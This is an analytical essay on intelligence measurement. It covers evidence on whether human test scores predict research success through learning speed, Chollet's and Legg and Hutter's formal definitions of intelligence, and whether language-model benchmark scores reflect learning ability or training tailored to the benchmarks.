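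Tests also predict success in job training, with an average correlation of around 0.50, as Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald report in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (2019). *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* found the same pattern as Hunter in an experiment where 200 undergraduates performed a simulated truck-dispatching job. Knowledge of the job predicted performance better than ability did, and ability affected performance through that knowledge.

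None of this measures how fast people learn. Path analysis estimates how large the effects would be if the assumed causal diagram were right, but it can't establish that the diagram is right. Someone who had good schools and an early interest in machines may do well on both the ability test and the job-knowledge test without having learned faster than others. Training success is also usually measured by a final score, which combines what people learned on the course with what they already knew when they started.

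The GRE's Subject Tests are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the learning explanation, that a test predicts well because it measures how fast someone will learn afterward. These tests mainly measure what students have already learned, yet they predict every outcome in the table better than the General Test does. Adding the General Test improves the prediction very little. For a combined measure of grades and faculty ratings, the correlation was 0.49 for the Subject Test alone and 0.52 for all three scores together. If general reasoning scores contained much extra information about how fast students would learn in graduate school, adding them should improve the prediction more.

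The results for jobs are similar. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, which summarises a large reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues, gives a validity of 0.40 for job-knowledge tests and 0.31 for cognitive-ability tests.

A knowledge test can still give some evidence of learning ability, because knowledge is partly a record of past learning, and a student who learned chemistry faster than others on the same courses may well stay faster. But a student who knows as much chemistry because they started earlier or worked harder would score just as well on the Subject Test. Kuncel and colleagues consider both a head start and greater interest as reasons for the tests' success, and say their data can't separate the two.

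### Gaps that close, widen or stay the same

If test scores predict how fast people learn, the performance gap between high and low scorers should change as they gain experience. Many psychologists have expected it to shrink. According to the *convergence hypothesis*, ability matters most to beginners, and people with lower scores catch up with enough practice.

Under the learning-curve formula from the start of the report, a gap can develop in several ways. The table shows a high scorer's lead over a low scorer in three imaginary cases. In the head-start case, the high scorer begins at 60 and the low scorer at 40, with the same rate (0.2) and ceiling (90). In the faster-learning case, both begin at 40 and have a ceiling of 90, but the high scorer's rate is 0.3 and the low scorer's is 0.15. In the lasting-advantage case, the high scorer's start and ceiling are both 10 points higher, and the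 rates are equal.

| Practice (t) | Head start | Faster learning | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

A widening gap is the clearest sign that high scorers are improving faster. A closing gap means that low scorers are gaining more per year, either because they learn faster or because they have further to go to the same ceiling. A stable gap means that both groups are gaining equally, so the score predicts a difference in level but not in current gains. But between about t = 3 and t = 7, the gap is nearly stable even though one of the two people learns twice as fast as the other. A researcher who began observing at t = 3 might therefore conclude that they learn at the same rate.

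For a long time the evidence on convergence was poor. Hambrick and colleagues' 2019 review found mostly small or confounded studies of experts. Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.33 among unranked players and only 0.10 among ranked ones, but this difference may reflect age rather than convergence, because nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked ones were adults. In a study of 263 Go players, the correlation between reasoning and choosing good moves was 0.21 for beginners, 0.33 for intermediate players, 0.27 for experts and 0.18 for professionals, and the groups did not differ significantly. Among pianists, practice accounted for 45% of the variation in sight-reading and working memory for another 7%, and working memory helped about equally at all levels of practice.

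In 2024 the same three psychologists tested the hypothesis on 10,088 people in 31 American military occupations. They used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines mathematical and verbal items, and job-specific measures of performance. They checked whether the gap in performance between high and low scorers was larger or smaller among people who had served longer. On average, this interaction between test score and time in service was close to zero. High scorers performed better, and their advantage changed little with experience.

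Riot IQ's *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable* reports in a short summary that time in service predicted performance better than the test did in many jobs, especially in the Navy and the Air Force. People improved as they served, but high scorers did not improve noticeably more per year than low scorers.

This is good evidence against convergence over the period these people had served. It also counts against the idea that high scorers steadily pull away because they learn faster on the job. But learning rates could still have differed earlier. Recruits train before they start work, and ability tests predict performance in training especially well, so a gap could have opened then and stayed roughly stable, as in the middle of the "faster learning" column. The comparison is also between different people with different lengths of service.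 If the weakest performers tend to leave early, the gap among those who remain may differ from the gap that existed when they joined.

The kind of work may also matter. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman distinguished consistent tasks, in which the same situation always calls for the same response, from inconsistent ones, in which the right response keeps changing. With enough practice, people can do a consistent task such as typing almost automatically, so general ability should matter less and less. Practice can't make an inconsistent task automatic in this way, so general ability should continue to matter.

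Farrell and McDaniel (2001), in *The Stability of Validity Coefficients Over Time*, tested this theory with records from the US Employment Service. They classified jobs as consistent or inconsistent and compared how well several abilities predicted performance among workers with different amounts of experience. The results only partly supported the theory, and here too the experienced workers and the beginners were different people.

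Research is among the most inconsistent kinds of work, since a researcher who has solved a problem moves on to another, and it requires people to keep learning. Suppose that 10% of what a researcher knows goes out of date each year, and that two researchers learn at rates of 0.3 and 0.15 towards the same ceiling. The faster one will settle at 75% of the ceiling and the slower one at 60%, where each loses as much knowledge each year as they gain. The difference in learning rate would then produce a gap that stays constant. So even if someone repeated the military study with scientists and found no interaction, learning rates could still be part of the explanation.

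### Reasoning, head starts, interest and opportunity

Any explanation has to fit the modest size of the effects, and recent work has made the effects for jobs look smaller. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), Sackett and colleagues combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between general ability and overall job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. An influential 1998 estimate was 0.51. Sackett's group lowered it to 0.31 in 2022, partly because they thought earlier researchers had corrected for more range restriction than most of the studies contained. The dispute continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), argue for continuing to use such tests in hiring and admissions.

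Hunter's 0.75 and Sackett's 0.22 conflict less than they appear to, because they use different measures of performance. Hunter's figure is for work samples, which measure how well someone can do a task when an examiner is watching. Sackett's is for overall performance, usually a supervisor's rating, which also depends on effort, reliability and getting on with colleagues, and contains plenty of error. Still, the lower figure leaves a lot of room for influences other than ability, whether or not ability acts through learning.

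The most direct alternative to the learning explanation is that research requires reasoning and the tests measure reasoning. A test at 13 could then predict success at 35 simply because people who reason well at 13 still tend to do so at 35. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) found that differences between people in general intelligence are highly stable from adolescence onwards, though much less so in young children. If, for example, scores at 13 correlated at 0.7 with ability at 35, and ability at 35 correlated at 0.3 with research output, then early scores would correlate with output at about 0.21 even if ability had no effect on learning. The observed effects are about this size. Hunter's direct path of 0.31 and the stable gaps in the military data also fit this explanation.

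Early knowledge better explains why the GRE predicts research success than why the SAT taken at 13 does. A student who begins a doctorate knowing more chemistry can take harder courses and start useful research sooner, even with an average learning rate. This would fit Koedinger and colleagues' finding, if it holds up, that students differ more in where they start than in how fast they improve. But a 13-year-old has learned almost nothing specific to a research field, and a simple head start in school mathematics should fade over twenty years as others learn the same material. For early knowledge to explain the long-term results, its benefits would have to accumulate, for example by getting a child into advanced classes, which lead to a better university and then to a better laboratory.

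Motivation probably explains some of the Subject Tests' advantage. Their lead over the General Test is largest for completing the degree, at 0.39 against about 0.19, and finishing a doctorate takes persistence. A student who has liked psychology since the start of college will usually know more about it and be less likely to quit. Interest may also affect which field people enter. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took tests of spatial ability in addition to the SAT. Among the 160 who had a publication or patent by age 48, mathematical, verbal and spatial ability together accounted for 18% of the variation in the kind of work they produced. People with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, and people with publications in the humanities or social sciences had the opposite pattern. They may have chosen the work they were best at, but people also tend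 to enjoy and practise what they do well, so it is hard to separate ability from interest here.

Access to good training is the hardest explanation to rule out. Stanley set up the precocious youth study partly to help the children it identified, and many of them took accelerated courses. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough educational help raises the chance of an exceptional career. A high score at 13 may therefore have contributed to later success by bringing a child better teaching. Comparing quarters within the study removes some of this problem, because all the participants had been through the same kind of talent search. Lubinski and Benbow also report similar differences after controlling for level of education and quality of university. These controls don't cover what parents provided before 13 or the attention the very highest scorers received afterwards. They could also remove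 part of the effect of learning ability, since fast learners are more likely to get into good universities.

Stable reasoning ability seems to me too well supported to leave out of the explanation. Faster learning plausibly contributes too, especially during training, but the evidence from jobs and admissions can't establish how much. Finding out would require matching young people on current knowledge, reasoning and access to teaching, measuring how quickly each learns several unfamiliar subjects, and checking whether the faster learners later do better research.

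## Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Comparing how well two people learn requires allowing for what each already knew and how much teaching each received. In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet made similar allowances in a formula for intelligence. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalize. *ARC-AGI Series*, the ARC Prize foundation's guide to the tests it bases on the paper, summarizes this as how quickly you can learn new skills, although the formula counts information and leaves out time.

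### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet distinguishes an *intelligent system*, which learns about a task, from the *skill programs* it writes to perform that task. A skill program takes in a situation, such as a chess position, and returns a response, such as a move. The program is a fixed record of what the system can do when it writes it, but it may store information while it runs, so it can still react to an opponent.

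A *task* is a source of situations together with a rule for scoring responses. During the *training phase*, the same cycle repeats:

1. The task presents a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The scoring rule gives the response a score, and the system receives feedback, which may be complete, partial, delayed or empty.
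5. The system updates itself, and the task moves to its next state, as a chessboard changes after a move.

When training ends, the system writes one last program. In the *evaluation phase*, this program responds to a new series of situations without further involvement from the system. The program's skill is its average total score over all possible evaluations. The examiner also chooses a threshold, θ, the level of skill that counts as solving the task.

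Chollet attributes skill to a program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. For example, a student might study for a term, write a set of instructions, and hand them to a clerk who sits the exam by following them. The exam result shows how good the instructions are. To judge the student, an examiner would also need to know what the student knew at the start of term and how much teaching went into the instructions.

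### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet uses *algorithmic complexity* to measure what a system knew and what it was taught in a common unit. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which uses the same idea for a rival definition of intelligence, gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros. A very short program can print this string by repeating one instruction. A long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

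*Relative* complexity, H(s | x), is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given x as input. The program can be tiny if x contains a copy of s, but if x is unrelated to s, it has to be about as long as it would be without x.

Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold on some task, and suppose it is 1,000 bits long. Chollet expresses all three quantities as fractions of this length.

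*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system already had before training:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] ÷ H(Sol)

If a program with access to the untrained system still needs 900 bits to produce the solution, P is 0.1. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so storing an encyclopedia of botany does not raise a system's P for chess.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that training offers:

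E = sum over training steps of [H(Sol | system) − H(Sol | system, new data)] ÷ H(Sol)

At each step, the difference in brackets is what an ideal learner in the system's position could have learned about the solution from the new data. Suppose a lesson contains 100 bits of relevant information. A system that takes it all in has 100 bits of experience, and hearing the lesson again adds nothing. If a system takes in none of it, it accumulates 100 bits of experience each time it hears the lesson. A system that needs a lot of repetition therefore builds up a large E, which can exceed 1.

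*Generalization difficulty* is how far a solution has to go beyond what worked in training. Chollet's example is a program that labels points on a line. The training data are two points, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True), and one of the shortest rules that fit them is "True if x is above 0". This rule fails in evaluation, which includes −0.1, a point labeled True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. The short rule left out information that was unnecessary for training but necessary for evaluation.

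Let TrainSol be the shortest program that responds perfectly to every training situation. Then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) ÷ H(Sol)

If TrainSol and the initial system together leave 600 of the 1,000 bits unspecified, GD is 0.6. Chollet also gives a simpler version that omits the initial system and describes how difficult a task is for learners in general. The formula for intelligence uses the version that includes the initial system.

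Chollet's verbal definition of generalization difficulty (GD) does not match his formula. He describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that TrainSol and the initial system "explain", but the formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. He almost certainly meant the formula, because he later says that a task has zero GD if the shortest training solution already works in evaluation, whereas the verbal definition would give that task a GD of 1.

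### The formula and an example

For one task and one course of training, the core of the definition is GD ÷ (P + E). The full version is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × sum over C of p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here ω is the value the examiner places on solving the task. C is a *curriculum*, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that fails after half of its possible curricula gets roughly half the credit.

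Take two systems that reach the same skill on a task, with ω and θ both set to 1:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GD ÷ (P + E) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

System B needed only a third as much experience as System A, so someone paying for the training might well prefer it. A still scores three times as high because B began with half of the solution and the task required less generalization of B.

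The score also depends on the threshold. As with Carroll's aptitude, changing the threshold can change which of two learners ranks higher. A system may learn the basics of a task from very little information but need much more to become an expert.

The formula has no term for computing power, time or energy. A system that searches through a billion candidate programs before choosing one gets the same score as a system that searches through ten, if they start with the same knowledge and see the same data. Chollet suggests that researchers could add such terms, but he considers efficiency in using information the most useful kind to study first.

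### Knowledge that counts against a system

Prior knowledge can lower a system's score in two ways. It increases P, and it can also reduce GD, because GD is what remains unexplained once the initial system is available. (Apart from small constants, GD can't exceed 1 − P.) Suppose a developer gives system A extra knowledge that raises P from 0.1 to 0.5 and halves GD, while E stays the same. The larger denominator alone would lower A's score from 1.5 to 0.75, and the lower GD reduces it further to 0.375.

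If the developer instead builds in knowledge that training would have taught anyway, P rises by as much as E falls, GD need not change, and the score stays at 1.5. The double reduction applies to knowledge that helps with the evaluation but that training did not supply.

Chollet's paper says that a system that could already handle the evaluation before training should score poorly, because it had little to adapt to. This penalty is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a system copes with what neither it nor its developer expected. It makes more sense for knowledge that a developer put in than for knowledge a learner worked to acquire. Someone who has just finished a mathematics degree will probably learn physics faster than before, and will get a lower score for doing so. The penalty could also be counterproductive for forecasting. The GRE Subject Tests, which mostly measure acquired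 knowledge, predicted research output better than the general reasoning tests did, but a university that ranked applicants by Chollet's formula would mark them down for that knowledge.

A related objection is that knowledge and learning strategy are hard to separate. Chollet argues that a test should correct for a system's innate knowledge about the world but not for its innate learning strategies, which are part of the intelligence the test should measure. However, the formula for P compares the solution with the whole initial system, including its strategies. In the example of points on a line, a system might begin by assuming that nearby points usually have the same label. This assumption is both a fact about many real datasets and a method of learning from them. If it starts the system closer to the solution, it raises P whether we call it knowledge or strategy.

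An examiner also has to decide what counts as the intelligent system. For a language model, it could be the training process, with the fixed-weight model as its skill program. The training data then count as experience (E). It could instead be the trained model, with its behaviour after reading some instructions as the skill program. The same data then count as prior knowledge (P), and GD may be lower. The same model giving the same answers can therefore get two different scores, and the formula does not determine which is right.

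Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers six possible definitions, including learning efficiency, and asks whether the terms in each mean the same thing for people and for AI systems. Chen's example of a term that does not is "memory", since we can add memory to a computer but not, in the same sense, to a person. "Prior knowledge" seems to have the same problem, since for a newborn child it means what evolution supplied, while for a language model about to take a test it may include much of what people have written. Chen favours a different definition, based on the ability to predict the future and to benefit from the predictions.

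### Quantities that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate P, E or GD for a real system. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, researchers would have to rule out all the shorter programs. Some of these run for ever, and there is no general method for telling which. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) notes the stronger result that no computable function is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the true complexity, however large that distance is. Researchers can find upper limits by discovering shorter programs, but they can't generally know how much shorter the shortest one is.

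Gurevich also shows that the choice of programming language matters more than Chollet suggests. Chollet considers the choice unimportant because changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, since a program in one language can include a translator for the other. But GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to both its numerator and denominator can change it greatly. Gurevich imagines a task where the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so GD is 0.01 and the task is rated as nearly the easiest possible. In a language where both programs are a million bits longer, GD is 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1, and the same task is rated as nearly the hardest possible.

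No sensible person would choose that second language. Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle agree on a language with very little built-in information. Until they do, even the exact definition doesn't give a single number.

The totals for A and B in the worked example show how the arithmetic works, but they are also probably too small to be realistic. System A's priors and everything that training offered contained only 40% of the information in the solution, but it produced a complete solution. A computer program can't output information that was in neither its code nor its input, except through lucky random choices. So if a system ends up with the shortest solution, P + E should be at least about 1, ignoring small constants, and the score should be no higher than about 1. If both systems found the shortest solution and learned without any repetition, their totals would be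 1 and their scores would equal their generalization difficulties, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so A would still score higher.

Chollet responds to objections of this kind by saying that the framework is valuable mainly for the change of perspective it offers people who build and evaluate AI. Gurevich largely agrees. Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and Gurevich thinks that the approach doesn't rest on it, but that algorithmic complexity can still be a source of inspiration. Gurevich doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient skill acquisition, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. That seems the more serious challenge. Physicists measured temperature usefully before they had a good theory of it,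 because thermometer readings matched one another and what people felt. Researchers would need to show something similar for skill-acquisition efficiency, for example that systems that learn one set of new tasks from little information also learn other sets from little information.

### Human tasks and human priors

Every score depends on which tasks the examiner includes and how much weight each one gets. Suppose one system scores 1.5 on spatial puzzles and 0.5 on analysing protein sequences, and another has the opposite scores. If puzzles have a weight of 3 and proteins a weight of 1, the first system's average weighted score is 2.5 and the second's is 1.5. If the weights are swapped, the second system ranks higher.

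Chollet accepts that the measure is human-centred and argues that any useful measure has to be centred on something. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Our universe contains only some of the possible problems, and human abilities are narrower still. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that when we call human intelligence general, we mean general across the range of things humans do, and that AI systems should be compared with people across that range.

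Because nobody can compute P, Chollet's practical way to make the comparison fair is to design tasks that require only knowledge everyone has. He identifies this knowledge using the Core Knowledge theory of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that people are born with a few basic systems for understanding the world or acquire them very early. One system lets an infant see separate objects, and another lets it see some of them as agents with goals. Two others deal with number and the geometry of space, and there may be a fifth for social partners.

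ARC Prize gives two reasons for this restriction. First, if a task requires only elementary knowledge, a good result is more likely to come from generalization than from learned facts. A task written in English would disadvantage anyone who doesn't know English, including an AI system that hasn't trained on English text. Second, if a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its result partly reflects how clever its developers were in supplying it.

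This is a modern version of Colvin's condition that everyone tested has had the same opportunity to learn. Adults probably come close to meeting it for objects and counting. For AI systems, a designer can make sure that a task needs nothing beyond Core Knowledge, but can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar tasks, which would make the model's P much higher than a person's.

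### Rewards across many environments

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid a human-centred choice of tasks altogether. They reviewed many earlier definitions and summarised them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An *agent* is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. An *environment* determines what it observes and how much reward it gets. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

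Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million.

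A system built for one task scores very badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can play only chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. The simple agent would lose every game of chess, but it ranks higher because it can improve a little in almost any environment.

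Learning counts in universal intelligence because an agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. Much like Chollet, Legg and Hutter say that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. They also prefer dynamic tests to ordinary IQ tests and think a machine could take over the examiner's role. But their formula doesn't divide by P or E, so an agent that starts with the right knowledge collects rewards sooner and scores higher. On the task in the worked example, B would probably beat A, since it reached the same skill with less experience.

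Which of two agents does better can depend on how long the examiner watches, as with the two learners at the start of the report. In Legg and Hutter's example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0 per turn, so its total overtakes the first agent's only after 640 turns. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a period by requiring that the total reward in every environment is at most 1, so each environment determines how much early and late rewards count.

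The two definitions treat simplicity in nearly opposite ways. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's formula counts a task only when the shortest rule that fits the training data is not enough to handle what comes afterwards. A task like the number sequence contributes nothing, because the shortest rule also gives the right answer afterwards and the generalization difficulty (GD) is therefore zero.

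*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is a practical reason to doubt that appeal, since a company that wants to know how an AI system will handle tax law has no reason to care most about the environments that are quickest to describe.

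Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", so they can't say how well people would do on it. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they suggest people may not have much more universal intelligence than some machine-learning algorithms. Chollet would presumably see this as a reason to choose human tasks. The measure also isn't entirely neutral, because the weights depend on the programming language used to define complexity, as they do for Chollet. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and reasonable languages, but admit they have no elegant solution.

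Universal intelligence is also impossible to compute exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test have different purposes. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. It is better to have a strong definition and keep improving the tests. Chollet could use the same defence, but it works only if the tests approximate the definition. For universal intelligence, a test could generate random environments and average an agent's rewards. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and also say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes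 progress in AI as a rise in a system's Legg–Hutter score, but calls the score hypothetical.

### Judging what a system can do

Some researchers prefer to set aside how a system acquired its abilities. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, 2023) proposes Google DeepMind's scheme for rating progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scheme's first principle is to focus on capabilities, not processes. Like Alan Turing, the researchers consider what a machine can do much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects on the world.

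The scheme rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one at least as well as the 90th percentile. On a single task, systems A and B would get the same rating because they reached the same level of skill. This is the right result for someone deciding whether to use either system for that task or assessing the harm it could do, since a system that can design a dangerous chemical is equally dangerous however much data it needed to learn how.

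ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects definitions based on automating most economically valuable work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, because it considers such automation a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Morris and colleagues like OpenAI's focus on what a system achieves, but point out that its definition leaves out abilities without a clear economic value.

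The disagreement is narrower than the slogan "capabilities, not processes" suggests. By processes, Morris and colleagues mainly mean human-like thinking, understanding and consciousness. In their third principle, they call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, and they include it among the tasks a general system must perform. They also say research into the inner workings of neural networks may eventually make it possible to measure processes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first step and proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems across a range of cognitive abilities.

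Treating learning as one capability among many avoids Chollet's uncomputable fractions and doesn't lower a system's score for what it already knows. But testing that capability still requires tasks the system has not already learned. If its training included similar tasks, a good result may show only that it remembers what to do.

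## The argument that a model's score shows skill and not learning ability

A person who scores 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems is probably good at learning other difficult things. It is less clear that a language model with the same score is. The argument for treating them differently has four premises:

1. People have limited and roughly comparable experience, so high skill is evidence that someone learns efficiently.
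2. A model's training is vast, differs from model to model and is mostly undisclosed, so high skill is not good evidence that the model learns efficiently.
3. Research requires learning what nobody yet knows.
4. Tests predict which people will succeed in research largely because the scores reflect how efficiently people learn.

If all four are true, static scores should forecast research ability less well in models than in people.

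### Chess and bought skill

Chollet draws this contrast between people and machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, using chess as an example. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which is true when people play it. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also have worked for learning many other skills. Deep Blue beat the world champion without any of these abilities, because its engineers had found a shortcut that works for chess and similar board games but for little else.

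Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. His extreme example of the second is a program that stores every situation in its training data, along with the right action. In a new situation, it copies the action stored with the most similar one. This program hardly generalizes, but it can master any video game for which its developer can generate unlimited examples.

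OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

Developers can also get a program to score well on an intelligence test without giving it the ability to learn. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in IQ tests. In Chollet's view, the developer of such a program has solved the test and written the solution down as code.

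The crudest way to raise a language model's score is to train it on the test itself. *BeyondBench* reports that the small model described earlier, whose score jumped on competition problems, also went from 83.2% to 99.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on the test's questions. Developers can also raise scores less directly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some models to a high-school student whose teachers teach to the SAT. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

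### The student with 10,000 hours of practice

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of the AI company SSI, applied the same idea to careers in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes all the standard techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career.

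Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme. Developers collect all the competition problems they can find, generate variations, and train the model on all of them. He also suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they will report. If models also generalize poorly, this could explain why they do so well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work. His example is a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

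The comparison makes the worry about models easy to understand, but it also counts against the premise that people have comparable experience, because one student practiced for 100 times as many hours as the other. A university that saw only their contest results could not tell which student learned faster.

A university could also infer from the first student's 10,000 hours of practice that the student is very persistent, and persistence helps people finish doctorates. A model's training is not evidence of persistence, because the amount of training mostly reflects the developer's budget.

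### Unequal experience matters more than vast experience

A simple calculation shows how much differences in experience matter. Suppose that a score is the sum of two independent parts, one for how efficiently the test-taker learns and one for how much relevant experience they have had. Let v be the spread of the experience part divided by the spread of the efficiency part. Then

correlation between score and efficiency = 1 ÷ √(1 + v²)

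If experience varies half as much as learning efficiency, the correlation between score and efficiency is 0.89, and a high score is good evidence of efficient learning. The correlation falls to 0.71 if the two vary equally, and to 0.32 if experience varies three times as much as efficiency.

The average amount of experience doesn't appear in the formula, so if every model had trained on the same trillions of words, their scores would rank them by efficiency as well as the scores of identically schooled children would. The huge amount of training matters when comparing a model with a person. The problem with comparing models with one another is that their training differs. Secrecy makes this worse, because an examiner who knew how the training differed could try to correct for it.

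People's experience also varies, since some children have better schools, private tutors or coaching for the test. This is Colvin's old problem, and it means that v is not zero for people. But time limits how far people's experience can vary, while developers have no such limit when they train a model. Practising for 10,000 hours takes five years at 40 hours a week, and few 13-year-olds sitting the SAT could have done close to that much.

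Models probably differ more in relevant experience on some benchmarks than on others. Leading developers all draw heavily on the public internet, so their models may have had fairly similar exposure to a subject like medieval history. The developers are likely to differ more in the practice material they commission, and they have most reason to commission it for commercially valuable skills and famous benchmarks. Scores on obscure tests that no developer has targeted may therefore be better evidence of efficient learning than scores on the tests that companies advertise.

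### Scores that predict for other reasons

Even if a model's score is weak evidence of how it learns, the score could still predict how well it does research. In people, learning speed is only one plausible reason why tests predict research success, and the evidence supports stable reasoning ability at least as well. If researchers succeed partly because they use the same reasoning in their work as in the test, a model can benefit from that reasoning however it acquired it, just as someone who needed 10,000 hours to become good at proofs can still use that skill.

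Benchmark scores can also predict models' research ability for reasons that don't apply to people. A developer with a lot of computing power can use it to improve both a model's benchmark results and its usefulness in research, so the two will tend to rise together. This correlation would be useful in the same way as the employer's block test, but it would last only as long as developers kept dividing their efforts between the two in a similar way. If one developer started training heavily for the benchmark, its model's score would rise without a matching improvement in research.

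The conclusion also compares models with people, and GRE scores predict people's research output only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2. Models released over several years differ far more in ability than graduate school applicants do, and a wider range of ability tends to raise a correlation. Scores could therefore easily predict research better across several generations of models than across people, while still being a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at research.

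A narrower version of the argument avoids these problems. In this version, a model trained for a test often has less general skill than a person with the same score. A person who solves hard problems on a test can usually solve related problems that the test leaves out, but a model trained for the test may not be able to. This version depends on how well models generalize from their training, not on why tests predict human careers.

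### What fixed weights can learn to do

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that models generalize well if their training is broad enough. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a small collection of mostly literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it could continue the pattern, which amounted to fitting a line to the data. Amodei says that developers now train models in a wide range of practice environments for the same reason. They want the model to generalize and don't expect to cover every skill it will need.

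If this is right, training can give a model a general procedure for adapting as well as a stock of skills. The model can use this procedure without changing the weights that store it. Similarly, a scientist's habit of changing one variable at a time stays the same across experiments and helps the scientist learn from each one. Chollet's framework also allows for this, since a finished skill program may include some ability to adapt to new situations within its task.

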